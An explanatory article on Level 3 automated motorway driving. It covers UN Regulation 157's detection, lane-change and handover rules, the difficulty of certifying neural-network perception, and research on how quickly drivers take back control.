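# Level 3 automated highway driving and the certification of learned perception

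## What is Level 3 highway driving, and what do neural networks do in it?

In Level 3 automated highway driving, a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals them to. Until they do, the car's software has to detect every hazard. Much of that software consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on example data instead of rules written by an engineer. The main legal basis for such cars in Europe and Japan is UN Regulation 157, an international approval rule that covers these systems under the name "automated lane keeping systems". Mercedes-Benz received German approval for one in 2021.

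SAE International, an engineering association, defines the levels of driving automation in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They run from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. A level applies to the function in use at a given moment rather than to the whole car, so the same car can drive at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later. The scale defines terms and has no legal force of its own. Manufacturers assign the level to their own systems.

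### A lost load at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose a wooden pallet has dropped off a lorry and lies flat in the lane ahead.

At Level 2 the car keeps its lane and its distance, while the driver watches the road and has to spot the pallet and brake or steer round it. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an earlier edition with the same six levels, warns that a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, which is why it needs a supervisor. The system or a separate emergency braking function may brake for the pallet, but the driver still has a duty to respond. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the SAE document, gives the test "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Someone reading a phone at Level 2 when the pallet appears is still the driver, because the roles depend on the system's design and not on what the person actually does.

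At Level 3 the car has to detect the pallet, because nobody in it has to be watching the road. It brakes, and if it cannot get past by itself, it asks the person to take over and keeps driving until they take the wheel and steer round the pallet. Under the joint ISO edition of the SAE text, which iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* reproduces in part, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. If the pallet lands so close that only hard braking will help, there is no time to hand over, and the car must make the emergency manoeuvre alone.

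At Level 4 the car detects the pallet and handles everything that follows. It may ask the person, who could be asleep, to take over, but its designers must not rely on a response. If the car cannot continue, it brings itself to a safe stop.

A Level 3 car takes over the watching that a person must do at Level 2, but the person must still respond when the automation can no longer continue. At Level 4, the car also handles that response, called the fallback.

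The SAE documents use the term "dynamic driving task" for the work that passes between the driver and the car. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route. A Level 3 system performs the whole task, but only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which its manufacturer designed it to work. All of these conditions must hold at once. For example, a system designed for dry motorways with clear lane markings is outside its ODD where the markings have worn away, even if the road is dry. The car must detect this kind of change too, in time to hand over to the driver.

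*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines the two remaining terms. A transition demand is the system's request that the driver take back control. The system may issue one for an event it can foresee, such as the motorway exit on the planned route, or for an unplanned event. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. A minimum risk manoeuvre is what the car does by itself, usually a controlled stop, if the driver does not respond or a severe failure occurs.

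Regulation 157 requires more than the SAE scale does when the driver fails to take over. Under the SAE definitions, a Level 3 system may be able to stop safely on its own only in some circumstances, such as where the road has a free hard shoulder. The regulation requires a minimum risk manoeuvre every time, even if the car can only stop in its lane.

### From the sensors to the brakes

The software that has to deal with the pallet usually works as a chain, starting with the sensors. A camera records brightness and colour in fine detail but does not measure distance. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and relative speed directly, in the dark and in rain, but it gives only a coarse outline, and dry wood reflects it weakly. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which fog and spray can spoil. Many systems add a detailed map, which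 shows where the lanes run beyond the range of the sensors but does not show a pallet that fell a minute ago.

Perception turns the sensor data into a description of the road, the lanes and other road users. For the pallet, a good result would be an entry such as "stationary obstacle, own lane, 100 metres". This is hard because a standard European pallet is only about 14 centimetres high. At 100 metres it spans less than a tenth of a degree, or a few rows of pixels in many car cameras. At 130 km/h, the top speed under Regulation 157, the car covers those 100 metres in less than three seconds.

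Prediction then estimates where the other road users will be over the next few seconds. For example, it estimates whether the van in the left lane will draw level or drop back. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Here, the car might brake firmly and stay in its lane because the van leaves no gap. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

An error at one stage of this chain affects the stages after it. If perception misses the pallet, planning will produce a smooth, comfortable path straight over it and control will follow that path accurately, with both stages working as intended.

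Level 3 systems use trained networks mainly for perception, because nobody has found a way to write down by hand what a pallet looks like from every angle, in every light, half hidden by the car in front. Prediction often uses networks as well. Planning commonly combines explicit rules, numerical optimisation and, increasingly, learned components, while control remains mostly conventional engineering. Carmakers publish little about the exact division in the cars they sell, but the dependence on machine learning is not in dispute. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) starts from the premise that automated driving systems rely on machine learning and on combining sensors.

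Designers can give the networks a smaller or larger share of the chain, and the choice affects what anyone can check afterwards.

In object-by-object perception, networks produce a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, and separate software decides how to respond. An engineer can compare the list with the scene and find, for example, that a pallet on the road is missing. But a detector that sorts objects into cars, lorries, motorcycles and people has no category for a pallet, and the system may miss it unless its designers added a general obstacle class or a separate check for free road.

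In direct perception, the network skips the list and goes straight from the camera image to a quantity the car can drive by, such as the next waypoint, a point on the road for the car to aim at. If the waypoint lies on the pallet, the output is clearly wrong, but it doesn't show whether the network missed the pallet or detected it and placed the waypoint badly.

In end-to-end driving, the learned part covers every step from sensor data to a planned path, or even to steering and braking commands. Such a system may have no boundary between perception and planning where an engineer could inspect a description of the road, though some designs produce one as an additional output.

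### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a calculation that passes numbers, here the pixel values of an image, through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The last layer gives the answer, for example a score for "obstacle in lane". A large network has millions of weights or more, and engineers do not choose them one by one.

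Training sets them. In supervised learning, the usual method for perception, people or other software first label a large collection of images with the right answers. Write x for an image, u for its label and h_θ(x) for the network's output, where θ stands for all the weights together. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output is from the label. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the n labelled examples small:

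(1/n) · [ℓ(h_θ(x₁), u₁) + … + ℓ(h_θ(xₙ), uₙ)]

Training starts with random weights and makes a small change to each one to reduce the loss, repeating this many times. The developers then usually freeze the weights and install the network in the car.

That formula contains no term for pallets, or for any image outside the collection. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers and researchers from aviation, rail and the car industry, list as a basic difference from ordinary software that data, rather than written instructions, determine what a learned component does. They also separate three ways in which a trained network can fall short of the function its designers wanted. The chosen kind of network may be unable to represent that function with any weights (approximation error). The weights that best suit the training examples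 may not suit other inputs, because the examples are only a sample of the possible inputs (estimation or generalisation error). The search may settle on weights that are not the best available even for the examples (optimisation error).

For the pallet, generalisation error is the main worry. The training images may include hundreds of pallets but none that is wet, grey and lit from behind by a low sun. The network's response to such an image is in a sense already fixed, because the weights are frozen and anyone with the image could run the calculation. But that response isn't written down anywhere, and no part of the network corresponds to a rule such as "report any solid object in the lane". In conventional code, a reviewer can find the line that triggers braking below a certain distance and compare it with the requirement, but a network is stored as a table of numbers, with no such line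 to check.

Developers cannot test every possible input either. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, and nobody has an exact description of the ones that a motorway could produce. Developers can instead test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training. This gives an error rate for images of the same kind, but the rate may differ on another road, in another season or with another camera.

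### Why a missed object matters more at Level 3

At Level 2, a pallet that the software misses leads to a collision only if the driver also fails to deal with it in time. The chance of both failures is the chance that the software overlooks a hazard multiplied by the chance that the driver then fails to deal with it. With invented figures, if the software overlooks one hazard in 1,000 and the driver catches 95% of those, one in 20,000 gets past both. At Level 3, the person may be watching a film and is very unlikely to catch what the software overlooks, so about one hazard in 1,000 gets through. The software would have to overlook about a twentieth as many hazards to match the Level 2 result.

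The comparison makes Level 2 look slightly safer than it is, because people who supervise a system that rarely errs tend to let their attention drift. This makes q larger in practice than it would be for someone driving unaided. Still, a driver who looks up now and then provides some protection against hitting a pallet.

At Level 3, the software issues a transition demand only when it detects a reason to. It can issue one when it detects heavy rain, but if it overlooks a pallet on the road, the car drives on without a warning. SAE does expect the person to respond to a few failures, such as a burst tyre, without a demand, but a person can feel those failures and can't feel a pallet until the car hits it.

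The car's fault detection may not help either. Regulation 157 requires the system to check continuously for failures and to monitor the detection range of its sensors, but a network can overlook a wet pallet even when every sensor and processor is working properly.

### Who certifies the car

Certification, in the broad sense that Delseny and colleagues use, need not involve an outside authority. The relevant countries differ on whether certifying a car requires one.

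Europe and Japan use type approval before vehicles are sold. In this procedure, an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the rules (European Union, 2024). Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer submits documents and one representative vehicle, and the approval covers the cars built to that type. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals.

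A technical service carries out much of the examination. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, explains in *Technical services* that the authority designates such bodies to test and assess vehicles on its behalf. For a Level 3 system, the technical service runs track and road tests. It also inspects the manufacturer's approach to safety, because the tests can cover only some of the situations that the car will meet.

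The United States relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve the vehicles beforehand (NHTSA, *OVSC mission*), but it has run a programme of compliance tests since 1968.

Under either arrangement, someone has to draw a conclusion about all future driving from limited evidence, usually by making a safety case. *Safety case* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. One claim might be that the car stops for any solid object above a certain height, anywhere in its operational design domain. The evidence might be track tests with a dozen objects and a perception network's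 error rate on stored images. Whoever makes the argument has to explain why those results hold for a pallet that was in neither the tests nor the images.

Regulation 157 covers lane keeping on motorways only. In June 2026 the UN forum responsible for it approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

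## What must the car detect and decide without the driver?

UN Regulation 157 specifies the duty to notice hazards as distances, times and braking rates. Its first version took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, so in practice it covered traffic jams. Germany's expert had already proposed a limit of 130 km/h to the responsible UN working party in September 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020), part of an online archive of vehicle regulations. A revised text, the "01 series of amendments", brought in the higher limit in January 2023 and also introduced automatic lane changes.

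Four supplements have since amended the revised text. The first three, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, deal with data recording, references to other regulations and electromagnetic interference. The fourth tightens the lane-change rules and applies from 11 January 2026, according to the Italian transport ministry's circular *Supplemento 4 alla Serie 01 di Emendamenti al Regolamento 157* (2025). The summaries show no change to the distances and times for seeing ahead, following or braking. Later drafts mostly concern scope and procedure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), one that went forward for a vote in June 2026 would exempt systems approved under the new general rules for automated driving, and another, due for a vote in March 2027, sets out how approval authorities consult one another.

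### How far ahead the car must see

The manufacturer declares the system's top speed and its forward detection range, measured from the front of the car. The United Nations text of 2023 sets a minimum range for each top speed, assuming the car brakes at 5 m/s². That is firm braking, roughly half of what good tyres allow on a dry road, and anything harder counts as an emergency manoeuvre.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Subtracting this from the minimum range gives the distance the car may cover before its brakes take hold, and dividing that distance by v gives the time within which they must do so.

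| Top speed | Minimum range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Remainder | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 27.8 m | 18.2 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49.4 m | 10.6 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77.2 m | 12.8 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130.4 m | 19.6 m | 0.5 s |

The time margin falls by half between 60 and 80 km/h and then stays at about half a second. The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target" and generate a control signal. Read literally, this means that the system must have recognised a target by the time it is 150 metres away, so the first useful images have to come from further away, and the half second only has to cover building up brake pressure. Half a second would be very little if the system also had to collect several images, confirm that the object is real and choose a response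 in that time.

Emergency braking provides some reserve. At 8 m/s², a car stops from 130 km/h in about 82 metres, so with a 150-metre range it can travel for 1.9 seconds before braking must start, instead of 0.5. That reserve depends on a dry road and on the traffic behind also being able to stop.

The declared top speed applies only in good conditions. When the road is slippery or the sensors' range is reduced, the system must lower its speed limit so that it can still stop for a blocked lane. If fog cuts the detection range to 60 metres, for example, the table allows 80 km/h. If the fog clears but the surface allows braking at only 3 m/s², a car with a 150-metre range and a half-second delay has to slow to about 100 km/h. In poor visibility the system may also prevent activation or hand control back to the driver. All of this depends on the system correctly assessing its current detection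 range. For its continuous self-check, the regulation gives the example of confirming that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the car started.

Sensors also age. Stone chips scratch camera covers and vibration shifts mountings, so the definition of detection range accounts for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. The manufacturer must give evidence that ageing will not bring the sensors below the minimum values while the function remains available on the car.

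### Keeping its lane

Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a time gap to the vehicle ahead that grows with speed, from 1.0 second at walking pace to 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the country's traffic rules apply. The car must avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes at full force, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. If both vehicles brake equally hard, a 1.6-second gap gives the following car 1.6 seconds to start braking, which is easy for software that is already tracking the vehicle ahead.

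Stationary obstacles are harder, because the car may not be tracking anything when they come into view. The system must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane, at any speed up to its current maximum. If an obstacle blocks only part of the lane, a car with front, side and rear sensors may steer partly into the next lane to get past, but only if it cannot make a normal lane change and passing this way adds no risk.

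The regulation allows a car with sufficient all-round sensing to swerve across a lane marking in an emergency, provided that this is at least as safe as braking. But the system must aim to avoid such swerves for any hazard that was within its declared detection range before the situation became urgent.

The most exact rule for driving in lane concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The car must avoid the collision whenever

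TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. Braking at 6 m/s² removes the speed difference while the gap shrinks by v_rel²/(2 × 6) metres. Dividing by v_rel converts those metres into seconds of TTC, which gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes act.

If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and a van pulls in ahead at 64 km/h, the difference in speed is 10 m/s. The first term is then 0.83 seconds, so the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car closes 3.5 metres of that gap during the delay and the other 8.3 metres while braking. For a car at 130 km/h and a lorry at 80 km/h, the threshold is 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres.

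The rule applies these figures when the outer edge of the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The other vehicle must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point. Adding the 0.35 seconds gives the car just over a second between the first visible drift and effective braking.

In that second, perception and prediction must distinguish a lane change from ordinary wandering. A vehicle moving sideways at half a metre per second covers 36 centimetres in 0.72 seconds. In one of the regulation's driver models, wandering up to 37.5 centimetres from the lane centre is normal. The system would brake constantly if it reacted to every drift of this size, but if it waited for the tyre to cross the line, the 0.72 seconds would already have passed.

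If the other vehicle cuts in closer than the formula allows, the car is no longer strictly required to avoid the collision. It must still try to reduce the risk, and it must not switch itself off.

### People on the road

Pedestrians may not use the roads where these systems operate, but people sometimes get out of broken-down cars there. The regulation requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h and whom it would otherwise hit within 20 centimetres of its centre line.

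To stop from 60 km/h at 5 m/s², the car must start braking at least 27.8 metres before the pedestrian's path. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds, while the pedestrian walks 2.3 metres. Motorway lanes are usually no more than 3.75 metres wide, so the person is still outside the car's lane at the last moment when the car can stop without emergency braking. The software therefore has to recognise a person next to the lane and predict that they will step into it.

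In the United Nations' original 2021 text, the pedestrian duty applied up to the system's maximum operational speed, then capped at 60 km/h. The 2023 text more than doubled the top speed but kept the pedestrian duty's limit at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car must have "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision", but the text sets no figure for how well they should work. The duty to stop for a stationary road user in the lane, however, applies at every speed.

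### Changing lanes

Any system with a top speed above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. These systems therefore need to detect traffic behind them, even if they never overtake.

For an ordinary lane change, the main danger is a faster vehicle coming up from behind in the other lane. The regulation limits how hard the car may force that vehicle to brake. Written as a formula, the gap at the start of the manoeuvre must be at least

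Δv × 0.4 s + Δv² / (2 × 3 m/s²) + v × 1 s

where v is the car's own speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is travelling. The first term is the distance by which the gap closes before the driver behind starts to brake. The second is the distance by which it closes while that driver brakes at 3 m/s², and the third leaves one second of space at the end. The 0.4 seconds apply if the car has had the full width of the approaching vehicle in view for at least a second while moving towards the lane marking. Otherwise the delay rises to 1.4 seconds.

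If the sensors detect nothing behind, the car must assume that a vehicle is in the lane at the limit of its rearward detection range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the assumed speed for traffic approaching from behind is 160 km/h. If the car is driving at 80 km/h, the speed difference is 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s. The three terms are then 8.9, 82.3 and 22.2 metres, so the sensors need a rearward range of about 113 metres. The required range increases as the car slows, from 51 metres at 130 km/h to 156 metres when it is stuck behind traffic at 60 km/h.

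On German motorways without a speed limit, some drivers exceed 160 km/h. Suppose the car pulls out at 80 km/h with 113 metres of clear road behind it, and a vehicle doing 200 km/h is just beyond the sensors' reach. To leave the required one-second gap, the driver behind would have to brake at about 7 m/s², more than twice the intended limit. For this case, the formula gives a required sensor range of about 221 metres.

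Supplement 4 addresses this weakness by restricting where the car may change lanes. Since January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), the system may make ordinary lane changes only on roads where it can judge how fast another vehicle is approaching and cope with that speed. Coaches and heavy lorries may do so only where a speed limit applies to every category of vehicle in the lane they are entering. The approval process determines how a carmaker shows that its system can handle the speeds on a motorway with no speed limit.

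When the UN adopted the 130 km/h limit, the European motorcyclists' federation FEMA said in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022) that motorcycle safety had to come first in fast lane changes. A motorcycle is narrow and can approach quickly. The rule for an apparently empty lane protects its rider only if the car can detect motorcycles at the full rearward range it uses in its calculation.

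A car that changes lanes must also be able to detect vehicles at least nine metres to each side of its centre. This range covers much of the lane beyond the one it is entering, where another driver may be heading for the same gap. The system must infer that driver's intentions from the vehicle's movement, its indicators and the surrounding traffic. The manufacturer must declare the area in which the sensors can detect whether an indicator is flashing. If another vehicle is in a part of the relevant area where the sensors cannot detect this, the car may not start to change lanes, with a few exceptions, such as when that vehicle's movement clearly does not conflict with the lane change.

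The limits are looser during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car may make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 m/s², and the final gap may shrink to half a second if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. With the same 0.4-second delay, the required gap falls from 113 to about 87 metres when the car is travelling at 80 km/h and the approaching vehicle at 160 km/h.

### The competent and careful driver

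No list of rules covers every situation on a motorway. Where the rules don't apply, the regulation requires the car to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". It also defines unreasonable risk as a level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle with a competent and careful driver.

Annex 3 of the regulation quantifies this driver's performance with two computer models, which manufacturers may use as guidance. The models simulate three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A crash counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it, and the automated car should then avoid it too. Otherwise it counts as unpreventable, although under the annex, automated cars are still expected to avoid some of these crashes.

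In the first model, a simulated driver reacts to a cut-in in fixed steps. The driver starts to perceive a risk when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. Recognising the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and starting to brake takes another 0.75. The braking force then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5.8 metres before braking starts, by another 2.5 metres while the force builds up and by half a metre at full braking. The simulated driver therefore cannot avoid a collision if the gap is less than about 8.8 metres when the driver first perceives the risk. A cut-in also counts as dangerous in this model only when the time to collision is below two seconds.

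In the second model, the driver anticipates. The simulation first checks whether the other vehicle will reach the car's path before the car has passed it. If so, it compares the gap with two distances:

d_safe = v × 0.75 s + v² / (2 × 4 m/s²) − u² / (2 × 7 m/s²) + 2 m

d_unsafe = v × 0.75 s + v² / (2 × 6 m/s²) − u² / (2 × 7 m/s²)

Here v is the car's speed and u is the other vehicle's speed. At the safe distance, the driver could react in 0.75 seconds and stop with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², even if the other vehicle braked fully at 7 m/s². At the unsafe distance, the driver would need maximum braking of 6 m/s² to stop. Between these distances, the simulated driver brakes gently at first and more firmly as the gap shrinks. A second check uses the closing speed to trigger harder braking when a collision is near.

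The two models respond very differently when a van travelling at 64 km/h cuts in front of a car travelling at 100 km/h. The safe distance is 97 metres and the unsafe distance is 63 metres. Under the second model, the car already brakes at 2.2 m/s² when the van is 80 metres ahead. Under the first model, the cut-in does not count as dangerous until the gap falls to 20 metres, when the time to collision reaches two seconds.

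The second model's developers compared it with three others on real traffic data. It was the best at separating preventable from unpreventable events, and the UN added it to the regulation. That comparison did not show how either model would perform in a real emergency. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models in simulations of 38 near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in. The events came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors in their own cars. In these counterfactual simulations, the researchers kept the other vehicle's movements and replaced the real driver's response with the model's.

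Both models behaved rather differently from the people in the recordings, and one was generally late. Olleja and colleagues concluded that neither performed like the competent and careful driver it should represent. A late model makes the standard too lenient, because a crash can be classed as unpreventable even though an ordinary driver avoided it. A model that brakes much earlier than people do makes the standard too strict, and a carmaker could fairly object that no human meets it.

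The sample is small and covers only one of the three situations. It also favours the human drivers, because in every near-crash somebody avoided the crash. A fuller comparison would include similar cut-ins that ended in a collision. Still, a benchmark for competent drivers should handle emergencies in which ordinary volunteers avoided crashing, so the finding counts against using either model as a pass mark without further work. No published reply appears to have rebutted it.

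Even a perfectly validated model of this kind would leave out a large part of the problem. In both models, the driver always sees the other vehicle within a fraction of a second. The models can show how soon a car should brake for a van it has detected, but they provide no standard for how often it may fail to detect the van.

### Which objects, and how often?

The regulation is precise about range and timing but much less so about which objects the car must recognise at that range, and it gives no figure for how often recognition may fail.

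The regulation does not clearly cover a pallet in the lane. The technical service checks the declared forward range using a road user, such as another vehicle, as the target. The regulation sets no minimum size for an obstacle and does not define when a lane is "blocked", so a pallet 14 centimetres high may or may not qualify, although hitting one at 130 km/h could wreck a tyre or throw the car off course. A fallen load does require a transition demand, but only "upon detection", so a car that fails to detect the pallet has no duty to issue one.

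The definition of detection range sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". A system that recognises 99 out of 100 stationary cars at 150 metres could seem reliable in a short series of track tests, but missing one at motorway speed can be fatal. The definition does not distinguish this system from one that misses one in a million.

Paragraph 7.1.8 comes closest to addressing learned perception. Under it, a single perception malfunction "without failure" should not lead to a hazardous event. The regulation uses "failure" to mean the end of an intended behaviour, such as when a camera stops sending images. If the camera and processor work but the network mistakes a pallet for a shadow, that would be a malfunction without failure, although the regulation does not define the phrase. The manufacturer must describe how its design deals with such errors and convince the technical service that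 the design is safe.

One common answer is to use sensors that work on different principles. If the camera network misses a stopped car, the radar or lidar may still detect it. But the paragraph covers only a single malfunction. In a common-cause failure, one condition impairs several sensors at once. For example, spray from a lorry can blind a camera and weaken a lidar. Two networks trained on similar images may also overlook the same unusual object. It is unclear whether this counts as one malfunction or two, and whether the paragraph applies.

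The rules on safety documents also list missed and false detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the hazards the manufacturer must control. The remaining risk must not exceed that of a competent and careful driver, but the regulation doesn't specify how many objects such a driver would miss per million kilometres. Each manufacturer has to work out its own figure and defend it to the approval authority. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to that authority so that it could compare the figure with experience on the road.

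If a network reports obstacles on weaker evidence, the car will miss fewer pallets but brake for more shadows and plastic bags. At 130 km/h, with a lorry close behind, a full stop for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision. The regulation does not limit how often either error may occur, so each manufacturer chooses the balance between them when it tunes its perception software.

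## How does the car return control, and how much warning can it give?

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h, its planned route leaves the motorway at the next exit, and the driver is reading a magazine. Because the exit is known in advance, Regulation 157 requires the car to issue the transition demand early enough to stop by itself before the exit if the driver never responds.

The car has to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins that stop. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in that time, and stopping at 4 m/s², normally the hardest braking the regulation allows for this purpose, takes another 163 metres. A car that holds its speed must therefore alert the driver at least 524 metres before the exit, which is easy with a map on board.

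The car must issue the demand as soon as it detects either an unplanned event, such as roadworks that the map doesn't show, or a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

### From the first signal to the driver's hands

The demand begins with a visual signal, together with a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, the film stops. This rule does not cover phones or magazines.

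Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop unless something is in its way. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds and, if the car is moving, must then include a signal the driver can feel.

The driver has to hold the steering wheel to take over. During a transition demand, the automation may switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and the system confirms that they are attentive. Under the United Nations text, drivers count as attentive if their eyes are mainly on the road ahead, they are looking at the mirrors, or their head is turned mainly towards the driving task. A driver can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Braking without holding the wheel can slow the car, but the automation stays on and issues a transition demand.

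After the handover, the car is not allowed to switch by itself to another function that steers or controls speed continuously, such as Level 2 lane keeping. Emergency braking and stability control remain on.

During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the handover until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or block driver input that would cause an imminent collision. When the manoeuvre is over, the automation continues.

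### Checking that someone can take over

If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens their belt, the car issues a transition demand.

The system checks whether the driver is awake and able to respond by looking for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. It must warn the driver unless at least two such signs have each confirmed the driver's availability within the past 30 seconds. If the driver does not react within 15 seconds, the system issues a transition demand.

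Someone who falls asleep just after the last confirmation could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the demand, and for ten more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The system may act sooner, if it detects closed eyes, for instance, and the delay does no harm while the car can drive safely on its own. But these checks cannot establish how quickly someone would respond, because a person absorbed in a phone game still blinks and moves their head.

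### If nobody responds

Under the regulation, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car may start a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. A manufacturer may let the car wait longer. The driver can still take over while the car is braking, although the British Department for Transport's study of takeovers, *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), describes ten seconds as the time a driver has to take control. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes nine seconds, so a car that starts braking at ten seconds stops about 19 seconds after the first signal.

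After a severe failure, such as a loss of power supply or braking, the car may start the manoeuvre without waiting and brake harder than 4 m/s². Manufacturers must declare which failures trigger this response.

The car has to stop where the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest lane or its own lane. If it has to change lanes to get there, it normally waits until at least three seconds after the manoeuvre begins, and it switches from the hazard lights to the indicator while it moves across. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

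Once the car has stopped, it keeps its hazard lights on and stays where it is until someone drives it away. The driver must restart the car before reactivating the automation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), Supplement 4 adjusted the terminology for the system's status after a restart. The proposal's summary includes no change to the handover times.

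### Ten seconds is further than the car can see

When a hazard appears without notice, how much warning the car can give depends on its detection range. The regulation sets a minimum range for certain speeds, and at each of those speeds the car travels much further than the minimum range in ten seconds.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Minimum forward range | Time to cover that range without braking |
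|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 60 m | 2.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 90 m | 3.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

If a car with the minimum detection range is travelling at 130 km/h and detects a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, it must start braking at 5 m/s² half a second later to stop in time. Four seconds after detection, when the warning has to escalate, the car has already slowed to 68 km/h. It stops at 7.8 seconds, before the driver's ten seconds to take over are up. To hold its speed for ten seconds and still stop in time, it would need a detection range of about 490 metres.

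If the car left the braking to the driver, it would usually crash. The average takeover time in experiments is 2.7 seconds. A driver who braked at 8 m/s² from that moment would hit the lorry at about 78 km/h unless they could steer round it. The car therefore has to deal with most sudden hazards alone. The driver also can't act as a backup when the perception software misses an object, because the car issues no takeover demand.

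The transition demand is useful for changes that the car can foresee or handle for a while, such as an approaching exit, worsening rain, or a blocked lane where it has already stopped. Even then, the car has to drive safely until the driver takes over. If low sun is degrading the camera images, the same cameras and networks must still help steer the car for the next ten seconds. Slowing down helps if the system detects the problem, which is a separate difficulty for learned components.

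### How quickly do people take over?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

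Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although this figure is based on five or fewer studies. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, so a driver who took over slowly may have been able to do it faster.

In the presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers, warned that some drivers were much slower than the averages. They added that the analysis covered how long drivers took to intervene, but not how well they drove afterwards.

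Takeover experiments probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on an ordinary journey. Zhang and colleagues found that people were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and newer experiments still use repeated trials. Participants in *When Context Dominates* (2026) went through a series of takeovers, some while doing a memory task. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each person faced nine, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. Repeated trials are a sensible way to compare tasks or traffic densities, but a driver on the road might get a request after an hour of reading, weeks after the previous one.

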